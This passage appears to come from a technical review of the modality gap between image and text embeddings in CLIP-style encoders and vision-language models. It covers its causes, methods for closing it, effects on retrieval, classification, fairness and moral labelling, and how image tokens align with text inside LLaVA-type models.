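Liang and colleagues also tested whether the loss keeps the clusters apart. They took a trained CLIP model and moved all its image and text vectors towards each other. At CLIP's temperature of 0.01, the loss was lowest at the original distance of 0.82 and rose when the clusters moved closer. At higher temperatures, closing the gap became more favourable. When they trained the model further at six different temperatures, higher temperatures produced smaller gaps.

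In a simulation with six image-text pairs, two of them mismatched so that each image was closer to the other's text than to its own, the loss again favoured a gap at low temperatures. Without these mismatches, it no longer did.

Mager and colleagues explain why errors and low temperatures matter together. At a very low temperature, the loss for an image is roughly

Lᵢ ≈ (highest similarity to any caption − similarity to its own caption) / τ

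The contrastive loss is zero if the right caption ranks first, but otherwise even a small mistake makes it large. When the encoders can't rank every pair correctly, training can reduce the loss by making all the similarities between images and captions more alike.

Suppose ten images each have one right and one wrong caption. Nine images are closer to the right caption by 0.1, and one is closer to the wrong caption by 0.1. At a temperature of 0.01, their total loss is 10.0. Shrinking every difference to 0.01 reduces the loss to 4.1, although the same image is still closer to the wrong caption. At a temperature of 1, the same change would increase the loss from 6.5 to 6.9.

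When captions form a tight cluster far from an image, they are all about equally similar to it. But the similarities can also be nearly equal when image and text vectors share one narrow cone. The argument therefore better explains why clusters become tight than why they move apart.

Mager and colleagues trained two image encoders that began with identical weights. Each training pair consisted of two versions of the same handwritten digit, separately rotated, cropped and blurred with noise. At a temperature of 0.01, the encoders' outputs separated almost immediately and ended 0.75 apart. At 0.09, they ended only 0.07 apart. Neither a difference between images and text nor a difference in starting positions can have caused this separation.

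Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024) ran an even stricter test in *It's Not a Modality Gap*. They also used two image encoders, but gave both the same photograph in each pair and shifted the starting vectors so that the centroids coincided. After 1,200 passes through 2,048 photographs, the loss fell to zero. The centroids were only 0.06 apart, but a linear classifier's accuracy at identifying which encoder produced a held-out vector rose from 50% to 100%. They concluded that the loss creates the gap and proposed calling it the "contrastive gap".

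A gap like this could be too small to matter. If one entry were 0.03 for every output of the first encoder and −0.03 for every output of the second, and matched pairs were otherwise identical, the centroids would be 0.06 apart and a classifier could separate the outputs perfectly. Matched pairs would still have a similarity of 0.998.

Fahim and colleagues link the gap to the number of dimensions. When they trained CLIP with only three dimensions on 1,000 real image–caption pairs, the two clusters merged and spread over the whole sphere. They argue that with 512 dimensions, the embeddings fill only a small part of the available space.

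### Captions that leave things out

Schrodi and colleagues think the main cause is information imbalance, meaning that an image shows much more than its caption mentions. The image encoder has no information about which details the caption includes, so it can't match the caption's vector exactly. Once matched pairs are as close as training can bring them, the loss can fall further only if mismatched pairs move apart. Each mismatched pair consists of an image and a text, so the two clusters separate.

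One experiment tested whether the gap between image and text embeddings depends on how much of the image the captions describe. It used pictures of digits that varied in thickness, swelling, fractures, size and colour. The captions always named the digit and between one and five of these attributes, while the pictures stayed the same. The gap was smaller when the captions named more attributes. When they named all five, training closed an initially large gap.

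The same pattern appeared with about 9 million images and captions from the web. Schrodi and colleagues trained separate CLIP models on full, half and quarter captions, and the fuller captions produced smaller gaps. Removing poor image-caption pairs before training also reduced the gap, but much less at large scale. The best filter reduced the centroid distance from 0.73 to 0.35 in the smallest of four data collections, but only from 0.88 to 0.85 in the largest, where the relative gap fell from 0.59 to 0.53.

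A gap may also help a model express uncertainty. In the four-vector example, shrinking the first entries from ±0.6 to ±0.3 and enlarging the third entries to keep each vector at length 1 would widen the gap from 1.6 to 1.9. It would also reduce the difference between matched and mismatched similarities from 0.72 to 0.18, making the model less confident in its matches.

Schrodi and colleagues found signs of this when they continued training a model on quarter captions after it had been trained on full ones. The gap grew more when the temperature was frozen than when training could adjust it, but the predictions ended up similarly uncertain. They don't claim that the gap causes this uncertainty.

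They also built a minimal example to show that faulty pairs can make a gap optimal. It has two images and two texts on a circle, with a third of the pairings wrong. Searching in steps of 6°, they found the lowest loss with the image and text centroids about 1.2 apart. But at a temperature of 1, an arrangement without a gap does equally well. The ideal model gives the right text twice the probability of the wrong one, which requires a difference in similarity of ln 2, or about 0.693. Their solution has a difference of 0.692. Placing each image on its own text, with the two pairs 72° apart, gives 0.691, and a slightly larger angle would reach the ideal value. The example therefore shows that wrong pairings can allow a gap without increasing the loss, but not that they make a gap necessary.

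Captions also influence which details an image encoder represents. In another digit experiment, Schrodi and colleagues trained five models. The captions for each model always mentioned one particular feature, such as colour or thickness, which differed between models. Each model's vectors depended most on the feature its captions always mentioned. If web captions rarely mention what makes a scene harmful, image encoders might represent harm weakly, though the experiment didn't test this.

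### Where the explanations conflict

Yi, Douady and Chen (2025) argue in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* that neither the loss nor the cones cause the gap. They proved that with unlimited pairs and encoders that can place vectors anywhere, the loss is lowest when every image's embedding coincides with its text's embedding and the pairs spread evenly over the sphere. If each modality must stay in a cone of fixed width, the loss for the pair at the cones' centres is lowest when both cones point in the same direction.

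Schrodi and colleagues obtained a similar result without encoders. When they adjusted 1,000 random pairs of vectors directly, the relative gap fell from 0.50 to 0.006.

Yi and colleagues instead attribute the gap to dimension collapse, where vectors use only some of the available dimensions. If images collapse into one flat slice of the space and texts into another, matched pairs can't coincide, and the gap shrinks only to the smallest angle the two slices allow. They found that CLIP leaves some dimensions unused and that its image and text slices only partly overlap. However, their proof assumes the two slices and doesn't explain why training would produce them.

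These results don't necessarily contradict the finding that closing CLIP's gap increases the loss. Liang and colleagues moved whole clusters in a trained model, while the proof lets every vector move independently. Mager and colleagues assume that the encoders will always make some errors, whereas the ideal solution in the proof has none.

Experiments that start without a gap offer the most direct comparison:

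| Experiment | What each pair contained | Final centroid distance |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | A photograph and its caption | 0.75 |
| Mager and colleagues, temperature 0.01 | Two altered versions of a digit | 0.75 |
| Mager and colleagues, temperature 0.09 | Two altered versions of a digit | 0.07 |
| Schrodi and colleagues | A photograph and a copy, cropped half the time | 0.27 |
| Schrodi and colleagues | Two identical photographs | 0.06 |
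| Fahim and colleagues | Two identical photographs | 0.06 |

A gap can appear even when training starts without one. It was small when both encoders received identical inputs, and the large gaps arose when the inputs differed. The experiments used different networks and data, so the gap sizes are only roughly comparable, but the two experiments in which Schrodi and colleagues changed only the cropping support the same conclusion.

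Mager and colleagues present their result as evidence against explanations based on data, but they altered the two versions of each digit separately, so the paired images didn't contain exactly the same information. Their experiment fits the idea that differences between paired inputs cause errors that training can't remove, and at a low temperature the loss penalizes those errors heavily enough to produce a gap. If so, the information and loss explanations would describe two parts of the same process.

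### What the gap consists of

Most of the distance between the image and text centroids comes from a few entries of the embedding vectors. Schrodi and colleagues compared each entry's average for images with its average for texts. Most averages were close, but a few were very different, and two entries were enough to separate the modalities perfectly.

The difference between the means is only part of the gap. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied six contrastive encoders using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite each vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They added a small penalty to make matching images and captions more likely to activate the same features.

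Most features, such as those for colours, objects and actions, responded to both images and text. A few very strong features responded to only one modality and acted like a constant added to every image embedding or every text embedding, which accounts for much of the difference between the mean image and text embeddings. Other single-modality features represented content specific to that modality, such as signs of poor cropping in images or patterns of names in text.

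Shifting the vectors so that the image and text means were equal still left the two with clearly different distributions. Removing all the single-modality features nearly eliminated the gap, with little effect on image-text matching. Attempts to remove the gap by shifting vectors or deleting some of their entries have had mixed results.

The features shared by images and text lay roughly at right angles to the single-modality ones. If harm is a shared feature, the modality offset would barely change an image's position along the harm direction, just as the gap in the four-vector example doesn't change the first entry. Dhimoïla and colleagues didn't test harm. Their dictionaries captured only 74 to 88.5% of the variation in the vectors, so some of the difference between images and text could lie in the rest.

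### Larger encoders

Making encoders larger doesn't necessarily bring images and text closer together. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026) paired five image encoders (10 to 352 million parameters) with six text encoders (3 to 145 million). They trained all 30 combinations on each of two web datasets, then examined the vectors of the models trained on the larger dataset.

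Larger text encoders spread both image and text vectors more evenly over the sphere, but they also moved matching images and captions further apart. This second effect weakened as the image encoder grew and nearly disappeared with the largest image encoder. Larger image encoders moved matching images and captions further apart when the text encoder was small and closer together when it was large.

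These figures describe distances between matched pairs, which can change while the distance between centroids stays the same. But they suggest that the balance between the two encoders matters more than their combined size. Char and colleagues attribute the worse matching to overfitting, where a large text encoder learns details of its training captions that don't carry over to new ones. They retrained four models that had the largest text encoder, penalizing large weights more strongly in that encoder alone. Matched pairs moved closer together, and the image vectors stayed at least as evenly spread. More data might also reduce the overfitting, since the larger dataset had only about 11 million pairs, compared with 400 million for the original CLIP.

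## What changes when the clusters in a contrastive encoder are brought together?

Bringing the image and text clusters together greatly improves searches that rank images and texts in a single list. The effect on classification depends on the method. One kind of shift leaves the rankings unchanged and makes them more stable, while a simpler shift lowers CLIP's accuracy by 15 percentage points on average. Most of this evidence concerns search and classification. Two other studies deal more directly with values: an early test of offensive labels, and MoralCLIP, an encoder trained on moral labels.

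### Subtracting each modality's average

The simplest method is re-centring, which subtracts the average image vector from every image and the average text vector from every text:

x′ = x − mean(x)

y′ = y − mean(y)

Both averages become zero, so the modality offset disappears. In the earlier four-vector example, where the first entry encoded harm and the third encoded modality, the harmful image (0.6, 0, 0.8) and its description (0.6, 0, −0.8) both become (0.6, 0, 0). The filter that blocks everything whose similarity to the harmful description is above 0 now makes no mistakes.

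In *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied re-centring to CLIP and called the result GR-CLIP, for "gap-removed". They wanted to fix a bias in searching collections that mix images and text, where texts tend to score higher than images for a typed query just because they are texts. An irrelevant sentence can therefore outrank a relevant photograph.

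Researchers tested search across mixed formats by replacing a growing share of a collection of text documents with screenshots of the same text. A search tool that treated both formats alike would do equally well with any mixture. They scored the top ten results from 0 to 1 with NDCG@10, which rewards putting the most relevant items first. CLIP scored 0.22 when all the documents were text and 0.36 when all were screenshots, but only 0.02 when 99% were screenshots. The few remaining text documents filled the top of the list whether or not they were relevant. Giving every screenshot a similarity of zero, so that texts always came first, produced almost the same scores across the mixtures.

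Re-centring flattened the curve and raised the scores. Both formats used the same words and the encoder's weights didn't change, so this is good evidence that the offset caused the uneven treatment.

Li and colleagues also built a benchmark, MixBench, from four collections with equal numbers of images, texts and image-text pairs. The table shows each encoder's average score across the four. OpenCLIP and SigLIP are contrastive encoders similar to CLIP.

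| Encoder | Original | Re-centred |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 0.446 | 0.593 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 0.479 | 0.631 |
| OpenCLIP-B/16 | 0.537 | 0.624 |
| OpenCLIP-L/14 | 0.553 | 0.660 |
| SigLIP-400m | 0.408 | 0.672 |

The best re-centred encoder beat VLM2Vec, which gets its embeddings from a much larger vision-language model and averaged 0.633 at best. Re-centring also made it more useful to combine an image and its text into one vector. With the original encoders, a weighted average of the two usually did worse than the better one alone, but after re-centring it did better than either.

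The result of re-centring depends on which inputs go into the average. Li and colleagues used about 10,000 images and 10,000 texts from several training sets, and computed a separate average for queries because they are shorter than documents. One collection had such short queries that it needed its own average. A poor choice of inputs could weaken a harm filter. If someone computed the image average from violent photographs alone, subtracting it would remove much of what those photographs have in common, including the violence the filter is meant to detect.

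### A shift that leaves rankings unchanged

To classify a picture, CLIP compares it only with texts, so an offset that affects all the texts equally doesn't change the classification. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) shows that closing the gap can still be worthwhile in this case.

Their method starts with the modality offset g and removes any part of it that lies along directions in which the texts differ from one another:

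g′ = g − VVᵀg

The columns of V are the directions in which the text embeddings differ. Removing those directions leaves g′, which is perpendicular to all the differences between text embeddings. The method then moves every text embedding by g′, towards the image embeddings.

Bringing the clusters together this way changes the squared distance between an image and each text by the same amount. In the four-vector example, the squared distance from the harmful image is 2.56 to its own description and 4.00 to the other. Moving both texts by (0, 0, 1.6) reduces both squared distances by 2.56, to 0 and 1.44, so the image's own description remains the nearest.

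Bringing the clusters together improves robustness, which Chowers and colleagues define as the probability that the nearest text stays the same when random noise is added to the text vectors. Before the shift, the harmful image is at (0.6, 0, 1.6) relative to the midpoint between the two texts, and the difference between the texts is (1.2, 0, 0). The sign of the dot product of these two vectors, here 0.72, determines which text is nearer. The dot product multiplies noise in the third entry of the difference by 1.6 before the shift and by 0 afterwards. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 affects every entry of the difference but leaves the midpoint in place, the nearest text changes about 15% of the time before the shift and 0.1% afterwards.

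The researchers tested several pretrained encoders on image classification and on multiple-choice questions about images. Closing the gap between the image and text clusters made the answers more stable under random noise, and widening it made them less stable. Accuracy without noise stayed the same. Closing the gap also made the answers change less when the researchers rounded the vectors to a small number of values, as people do to save storage.

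For values, stability under rewording matters more. A filter should give the same result for "a scene of violence" and "a violent scene". In one test, the researchers replaced the correct answers with other correct answers and the wrong ones with randomly chosen wrong ones. Accuracy on these questions rose as the gap closed. However, the theory gives little reason to expect this, because the shift can only counteract noise that has some component along g′, and Chowers and colleagues found that rewording hardly moves text embeddings in the direction of the gap.

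A direction exactly at right angles to all the differences may not exist. A thousand class descriptions can differ along all 512 dimensions of an embedding, which makes g′ zero. The researchers therefore offer a version that ignores directions in which the texts vary only slightly. This version closes more of the gap but can lose some accuracy.

### Why a plain shift can backfire

Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, tested what happens without the correction for differences between texts. They used the method from *Mind the Gap*, which moves images and texts towards each other along the whole offset:

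x′ = x − αg

t′ = t + αg

At α = 0.5, the two averages meet, although rescaling every vector to length 1 afterwards can separate them slightly. Across ten image-classification datasets, CLIP's accuracy first rose and then fell as α increased. At α = 0.5, it averaged 15.1 points below its original level. A larger CLIP model lost 10.5 points.

Multiplying out the new similarity, before rescaling, shows what went wrong:

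x′ · t′ = x · t + α(x · g) − α(g · t) − α²‖g‖²

For a given image, the second and fourth terms are the same for every class. The third term, −α(g · t), depends on the class description t but not on the image, so it shifts a class's score by the same amount whatever the image shows. Since g is the average image minus the average text, this term is largest for descriptions that are close to the average text and far from the average image.

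Suppose g · t is −0.5 for "a violent scene" and −0.4 for "a peaceful scene". At α = 0.5, the similarity score rises by 0.25 for the first description and 0.20 for the second. Every picture that previously scored higher for "a peaceful scene" by less than 0.05 is now classified as violent.

Sato and colleagues call the result prediction-level hubness, meaning that a few classes become hubs that receive far more than their share of the predictions. At the setting with the lowest accuracy for each dataset, 33,804 correct predictions became wrong. On average, 67% of these went to five classes in each dataset.

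The bonus largely predicted which classes became hubs. The rank correlation between a class's bonus and the increase in how often the class was predicted averaged 0.80, where 1 would be perfect agreement. To test whether the bonus was the cause, the researchers subtracted it from the scores. Predictions became less concentrated on all ten datasets, and accuracy partly recovered on most of them.

This account also explains why studies of the gap seem to disagree. All three methods bring the centroids closer together, but the distance between them doesn't determine how well the encoder performs a task. A search of a mixed collection compares image scores with text scores, so a constant offset between them distorts the ranking. Classification compares only texts, so a shift can change the predicted class only if it changes some texts' scores more than others. The plain shift does this, but the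 orthogonal shift changes every class's score by the same amount.

Re-centring after the plain shift almost eliminated the problem. Across the tested values of α, from −0.5 to 0.5, accuracy varied by an average of 18.5 points without re-centring and 0.2 points with it. But re-centring also changed the accuracy of the original, unshifted model, by between −4.2 and +4.1 points depending on the dataset. One reason is that CLIP's original scores already contain a similar bonus, which is each description's similarity to the average image, and re-centring removes it.

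### Closing the gap during training

Unlike a shift, which moves whole clusters, training can move each image and text embedding separately. CLIP-Refine (Yamaguchi et al., 2025) trains a finished CLIP model further to reduce the gap. AlignCLIP (Eslami and de Melo, 2025) is trained from the start with one transformer and one projection layer that images and text share. This largely removes one source of the gap, the two encoders' different starting weights.

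Sato and colleagues compared CLIP-Refine and AlignCLIP with the plain shift. CLIP-Refine reduced the squared distance between the centroids by 0.177 without making predictions more concentrated. At its best settings, it corrected 6,430 predictions and made 3,547 correct ones wrong. On Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, its accuracy rose from 85.7% to 87.1%. AlignCLIP also reduced the gap without losing accuracy, but the only public version uses a different image encoder, so the comparison is less direct. For both methods, accuracy tended to be lower when predictions were more concentrated. This is only a correlation, because the extra training changes much more than the gap.

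Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics*, added two terms to the contrastive loss. The first is the average squared distance between each image and its caption, which pulls matching pairs together whatever the other pairs do. On its own, it could make all the vectors collapse into a small region. The second term prevents this by spreading out the midpoints of the pairs:

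L₁ = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − yᵢ‖²

L₂ = log [ (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ exp(−2‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖²) ]

where μᵢ is the midpoint between image i and its caption.

They were mainly interested in clustering, or sorting a mixed collection into groups by subject. The four-vector example shows why a gap makes this hard. A common clustering method minimizes the total squared distance from each vector to the centre of its group. Grouping the four vectors by modality gives a total of 1.44, while grouping them by harm gives 2.56, so the method would put the two images in one group and the two texts in the other. Without the third entry, grouping by harm would give a total of zero.

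The table shows results on MSCOCO, a large collection of captioned photographs. The V-measure rates from 0 to 100 how well the clusters match the true categories.

| Measure | Standard loss, learned temperature | Standard loss, fixed temperature | With the two added terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between centroids | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Similarity of matching pairs | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Correct match ranked first | 74.6% | 73.2% | 70.3% |
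| Clustering (V-measure) | 12.98 | 12.99 | 23.63 |

Grassucci and colleagues conclude that closing the gap improves clustering without harming retrieval, although the share of correct matches ranked first fell by 4.3 points on MSCOCO and rose slightly on two simpler datasets. The fixed-temperature model closed about three-quarters of the gap without improving the V-measure, so a smaller distance between centroids isn't enough to explain the gain in clustering.

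In another test that isolates the gap better, they moved the vectors of a model trained on videos, sound and captions without retraining it. Closing the gap raised the V-measure by 17.5 points and hardly affected retrieval. The gap can therefore prevent items on the same subject from grouping together, although the MSCOCO results suggest that removing most of it doesn't always help.

### The 2022 result on offensive labels

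The first study of the gap between image and text embeddings included a fairness test, which suggested that closing the gap could make some judgements worse. Liang and colleagues had CLIP choose a label for each of 10,954 photographs of faces from FairFace, a dataset labelled by race, gender and age. The options were 14 combinations of race and gender, four non-human labels such as "gorilla", and three crime-related labels such as "thief". The researchers counted how often CLIP's first choice was one of the seven offensive labels.

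They then used the plain shift in reverse, widening the gap from 0.82 to 0.97. The share of offensive labels fell for all seven racial groups in the dataset. For white faces, which had by far the highest rate, it fell from 15.7% to 13.7%. For Middle Eastern faces it fell from 6.3% to 5.2%, and for Black faces from 1.1% to 1.0%. Overall accuracy dropped by less than 0.1 percentage points.

Too small a gap led to more crime-related labels, while too large a gap led to more non-human ones, so widening the gap didn't always improve fairness. Even at a gap of 0.97, the rate of non-human labels for white faces rose from 0.2% to 0.4%, while the crime-related rate fell from 15.5% to 13.2%.

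The later work on hubness suggests an explanation. The plain shift gives each label a bonus that is the same for every face, and reversing the shift reverses the bonus. This pattern would result if the crime-related labels gain most when the gap narrows and the non-human labels gain most when it widens. Sato and colleagues didn't test these labels. But if the explanation is right, the numbers depend on how the 21 labels lie relative to the offset, and a different set of labels could give the opposite result.

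Liang and colleagues also tested CLIP with different gap sizes on a set of hateful memes. The best gap size raised accuracy only from 58.00% to 58.11%, so something other than the gap size was mainly limiting CLIP's performance.

### Training an encoder on moral labels

Closing the gap between image and text embeddings can't add moral information that the embeddings lack. Condez, Tavares and Magalhães (2025) tried to add such information in *MoralCLIP* by training CLIP to place images and texts with similar moral content close together.

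Their labels come from moral foundations theory, a psychological framework that divides moral judgement into five areas: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Each area has a virtue and a vice, such as care and harm, so there are ten labels. An input can have several labels, or none if it is neutral.

To label the images, the researchers started with the Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID), in which 2,716 people had rated 2,941 images. They removed the ambiguous images and trained a classifier on the remaining 2,401. They then used it to label 10,602 images from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and 1,997 neutral images from the web, bringing the total to 15,000. For the captions, they chose a model that would describe unpleasant scenes accurately, because many captioning models refuse to describe them or soften the description.

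MoralCLIP's loss combines the ordinary contrastive loss with a moral term:

L = (1 − λ) L_CLIP + λ L_moral

L_moral = average of (s − m)²

Here s is the cosine similarity of an image and a text divided by the temperature, and m measures how far their moral labels overlap:

m = 2 × (labels in common / labels in either) − 1

The value of m is 1 when an image and a text have identical labels and −1 when they share none. If the image has the labels care and loyalty and the text has only care, they share one label out of two, so m is 0. The moral term applies only to images and texts from different pairs. The best version used λ = 0.4.

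The formula lets images and texts have very low similarities. At CLIP's usual temperature of 0.01, an image and a text with identical moral labels reach the target of 1 when their cosine is only 0.01. The contrastive part of the loss doesn't require high similarities either.

Condez and colleagues tested whether a search would return items with similar moral content, counting a result as relevant if it shared at least one moral label with the query. They used the SMID part of a held-out set, which has roughly 120 images and their captions. The scores below are mean average precision, which is 100 if every relevant item ranks above every irrelevant one. A random order would score well above zero because many items share a label. Safe-CLIP is an earlier model trained to move inappropriate content to safer parts of the embedding space.

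| Encoder | Image to image | Text to text | Image to text | Text to image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 42.1 | 38.7 | 39.8 | 39.9 |
| Safe-CLIP | 43.9 | 39.2 | 40.5 | 41.0 |
| CLIP trained on the same pairs without moral labels | 42.4 | 41.0 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| MoralCLIP | 71.7 | 61.8 | 64.4 | 66.8 |

Training on the same pictures and captions without the labels made little difference, so most of the improvement came from the moral term. The moral groups became more separate but still overlapped heavily. Their silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separate groups and around 0 for overlapping ones, rose from 0.013 to 0.107 for images and from 0.000 to 0.058 for text.

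The new arrangement also changes what counts as similar. When the researchers searched with an old black-and-white photograph of a handshake, CLIP returned other black-and-white pictures, while MoralCLIP returned a person with a dog, people working together, two people talking and a thoughtful serviceman. MoralCLIP's results may suit a study of moral themes, but someone looking for a handshake would prefer a more literal match. The scores in the table are based on shared moral labels, so they don't measure how well MoralCLIP still finds an image's own caption.

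The labels are uncertain. Condez and colleagues checked the classifier against eleven people's answers on a sample of 200 images. On a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the classifier's agreement with the majority was 0.45 for care but only 0.02 for authority, barely above chance. People also disagreed with one another, most of all about fairness. Condez and colleagues still take these results as support for their labels.

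Nobody judged the captions separately, which is a more basic problem for cross-modal consistency. Each caption inherits the labels of its image. If a photograph shows a man hurting a child and the caption reads "a man holding a boy's arm", the caption carries the label for harm. MoralCLIP is therefore rewarded for treating a neutral sentence as harmful, and it can't learn when a picture should change how a sentence is judged. The researchers suggest that text scored lower than images because pictures contain clearer moral cues and CLIP's text encoder is limited. Captions that leave out the reason for their label would also lower the text scores.

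The results also don't show that MoralCLIP closes the modality gap. Each search in the table ranks only images or only texts, so the scores could rise even if the two clusters stayed as far apart as before. The researchers' embedding plots also show images and texts in separate panels.

The moral term could affect the gap because, unlike the contrastive loss, it depends on the actual level of similarity, but it doesn't reward overlap between the clusters. An image and a text from different pairs will often share few labels. This makes m negative, so the loss favours a cosine slightly below zero, which two well-separated clusters can easily satisfy. The evidence fits an encoder that represents moral content more strongly within each modality and in similar directions for both, which would correspond to larger first entries in the four-vector example. The third entry could stay the same, in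 which case a filter with one similarity threshold for images and text would still treat them differently.

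## What happens to the separation when an adapter feeds images into a language model?

Adding an adapter doesn't remove the separation. Image tokens usually enter the language model far from its word embeddings. In most adapter-based models that researchers have examined, the image tokens become more like text in the middle or late layers. How late this happens depends partly on how researchers measure it, and in at least one model it doesn't happen at all.

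### One image's path through LLaVA-1.5

LLaVA-1.5, the successor to the first LLaVA model, crops a picture to a square and divides it into 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 in total. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, describe the steps that follow. CLIP's image encoder produces a feature vector for each patch. The adapter then converts each patch's features, zᵢ, into an image token, hᵢ. It uses two matrices instead of the first LLaVA's one, with a non-linear step σ between them:

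hᵢ = W₂ · σ(W₁ · zᵢ)

The 576 image tokens go into the input sequence before the typed question, and the same layers process both. Each token can draw information only from the tokens before it, so the hidden states at the image positions can't depend on the question, as *Encoded but Unused* (2026) points out. A photograph of a kitchen knife produces the same hidden states there whether the user asks about cooking or about hurting somebody. The model has to connect the picture with the request at the later text positions.

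Information about an object stays mostly in the tokens for the part of the picture where it appears. Neo and colleagues chose photographs with a small object and replaced the roughly 33 tokens covering it and its immediate surroundings with an average image token. LLaVA-1.5 then left the object out of 72% of the descriptions that had previously mentioned it. Replacing 40 random tokens removed the object from only 2%. A weapon in the corner of a picture might therefore occupy only a few dozen of the image's 576 tokens.

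### The captioning loss

Training begins with pictures and their captions. The image encoder and the language model stay frozen, and only the adapter's weights change. Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, give the loss as the negative log-probability of the caption. Written out word by word, it is

L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, h₁ … h₅₇₆)

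where yₜ is word t of the caption. A word to which the language model gives a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11. Training adjusts W₁ and W₂ to make the right words more probable.

This loss does not compare image tokens with word embeddings. Suppose the layers that write the caption use only the first entry of each vector, and the embedding of "dog" is (1, 0). Image tokens of (1, 0) and (1, 8) would lead to the same caption and the same loss, although (1, 8) is 8 units away from the embedding of "dog". A real language model uses far more directions, but the adapter can still place image tokens far from word embeddings in directions that have little effect on the caption. The loss also doesn't penalize the adapter for losing details that captions leave out.

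Yang and colleagues measured distances at the input of a LLaVA model after this stage and found that image tokens were more than 30 times as far from text tokens as text tokens were from one another. Part of this difference probably comes from length, because image tokens tend to be much longer vectors. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (90, 120) are 145 units apart but point in the same direction. Each layer rescales its input before processing it, which would make these two vectors nearly identical in the first layer.

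Length still matters afterwards, because each layer adds its output to the original vector. Adding (−4, 3) turns (3, 4) by 45° but turns (90, 120) by only 2°. This may help explain why image tokens change much less than text tokens from layer to layer, as Shukor and Cord (2024) found in *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*.

The second stage, fine-tuning, also trains the language model, using questions and instructions about images. Among the few models that Yang and colleagues compared, those with a wider gap after the captioning stage tended to have a wider gap after fine-tuning too (a correlation of 0.93). Fine-tuning could still have changed the size of the gap, but the correlation suggests that the captioning stage is a sensible place to try to reduce it. Yang and colleagues tried this in the hope of making models safer.

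### A gap that changes from layer to layer

The gap in a contrastive encoder is between its final image and text vectors. In a vision-language model, hundreds of image tokens are separated from the text tokens, and the size of the gap varies from layer to layer. A wide gap at the input can therefore be harmless if later layers bring the image and text tokens together or can extract the same information from both.

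Huang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering Cross-Modal Alignment in Large Vision-Language Models with Modality Integration Rate*, combine the gaps at all layers into one score, abbreviated MIR:

MIR = log Σₖ [ ‖μᵥ − μₜ‖² + Tr(Cᵥ + Cₜ − 2(CᵥCₜ)^½) ]

The sum runs over the layers k. At each layer, μᵥ and μₜ are the average image and text tokens, and Cᵥ and Cₜ are their covariance matrices, which record how much the entries vary and which ones vary together. The parts of the calculation do different jobs:

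- Before computing anything else, the method divides all tokens at a layer by the average length of the text tokens there. Hidden states grow longer with depth, so this makes layers comparable while preserving differences in length between image and text.
- It then drops outliers, meaning tokens of extreme length.
- ‖μᵥ − μₜ‖² is the squared length of the modality offset at that layer.
- The term beginning with Tr, which stands for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, measures differences in spread and shape. For vectors with a single entry it reduces to the squared difference between the two standard deviations, so spreads of 0.5 and 0.2 would add 0.09.
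- The logarithm compresses the total.

Re-centring at every layer would remove the offset term but leave the covariance term. The layers with the widest gaps contribute the most to the sum. If three layers contribute 8, 1 and 1, the score is log 10, or 2.30. Halving the 8 lowers the score to 1.79, while halving one of the 1s lowers it only to 2.25. Huang and colleagues found that in most models the gaps are widest in the first few layers and image and text come together by the middle layers, so a low MIR mainly indicates a small gap in the early layers.

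Pairing photographs with unrelated news articles instead of their captions barely changed MIR. A low MIR therefore means that image tokens as a group are distributed like text tokens, but it doesn't show that a picture of a weapon lies near the word "weapon".

MIR predicted benchmark scores after fine-tuning better than the training loss did. Huang and colleagues also added a small trainable module that adjusts the image tokens at each layer. It lowered MIR and raised average benchmark scores by 1.5% for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.9% for Mini-Gemini. These gains are small, and the narrower gap may not be their only cause, because the module also adds trainable weights.

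### Where images start to resemble text

Shukor and Cord kept the language model frozen, so any convergence had to come from the adapter and from layers trained only on text. They found image and text tokens in separate narrow cones throughout the model. The cosine similarity between an average image token and an average caption token was about 0.1 in one setup and 0.15 in a LLaVA variant, but it reached 0.45 and 0.58 inside the layers, where it was highest just after attention. A layer's updates for images and text can thus be much more alike than the hidden states it adds them to, which Shukor and Cord call implicit alignment.

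Models with more of this alignment scored higher on benchmarks and described fewer objects that weren't there. But the comparisons were between stages of training and between variants of one model, and better training could have improved both the alignment and the scores.

Neo and colleagues looked for where image tokens begin to resemble particular words. They used the logit lens, which converts hidden states from earlier layers into word scores using the language model's final step. In LLaVA-1.5, tokens covering a sweater decoded to pieces of words such as "diamond", which describes its pattern. On 170 photographs with large objects, an average of 23.7% of the object's tokens decoded to the correct name at the best layer, which was on average layer 25.7 of 33.

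They also blocked attention between parts of the input to find out when the model used this information. Blocking attention from the final text position to the object's tokens and their neighbours had no effect in the first ten layers, but in layers 15 to 24 it reduced performance to 82% of its original level. The model therefore seems to collect information about the object fairly late, although the background of the picture contributed in the early layers.

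The logit lens reads hidden states with a tool made for the last layer, so it can make image tokens look unreadable in layers where they already resemble text. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, avoided this problem by using sparse autoencoders trained on text at each layer of the language model. They connected a frozen CLIP encoder to a frozen Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and trained only a linear adapter. If image tokens resemble text, an autoencoder trained on text should rebuild them well from a few of its features. The autoencoders did this well from about layer 18 of 26, where the active features also began to match the picture's content. They did it poorly in the early layers, so late alignment is not just a product of the logit lens.

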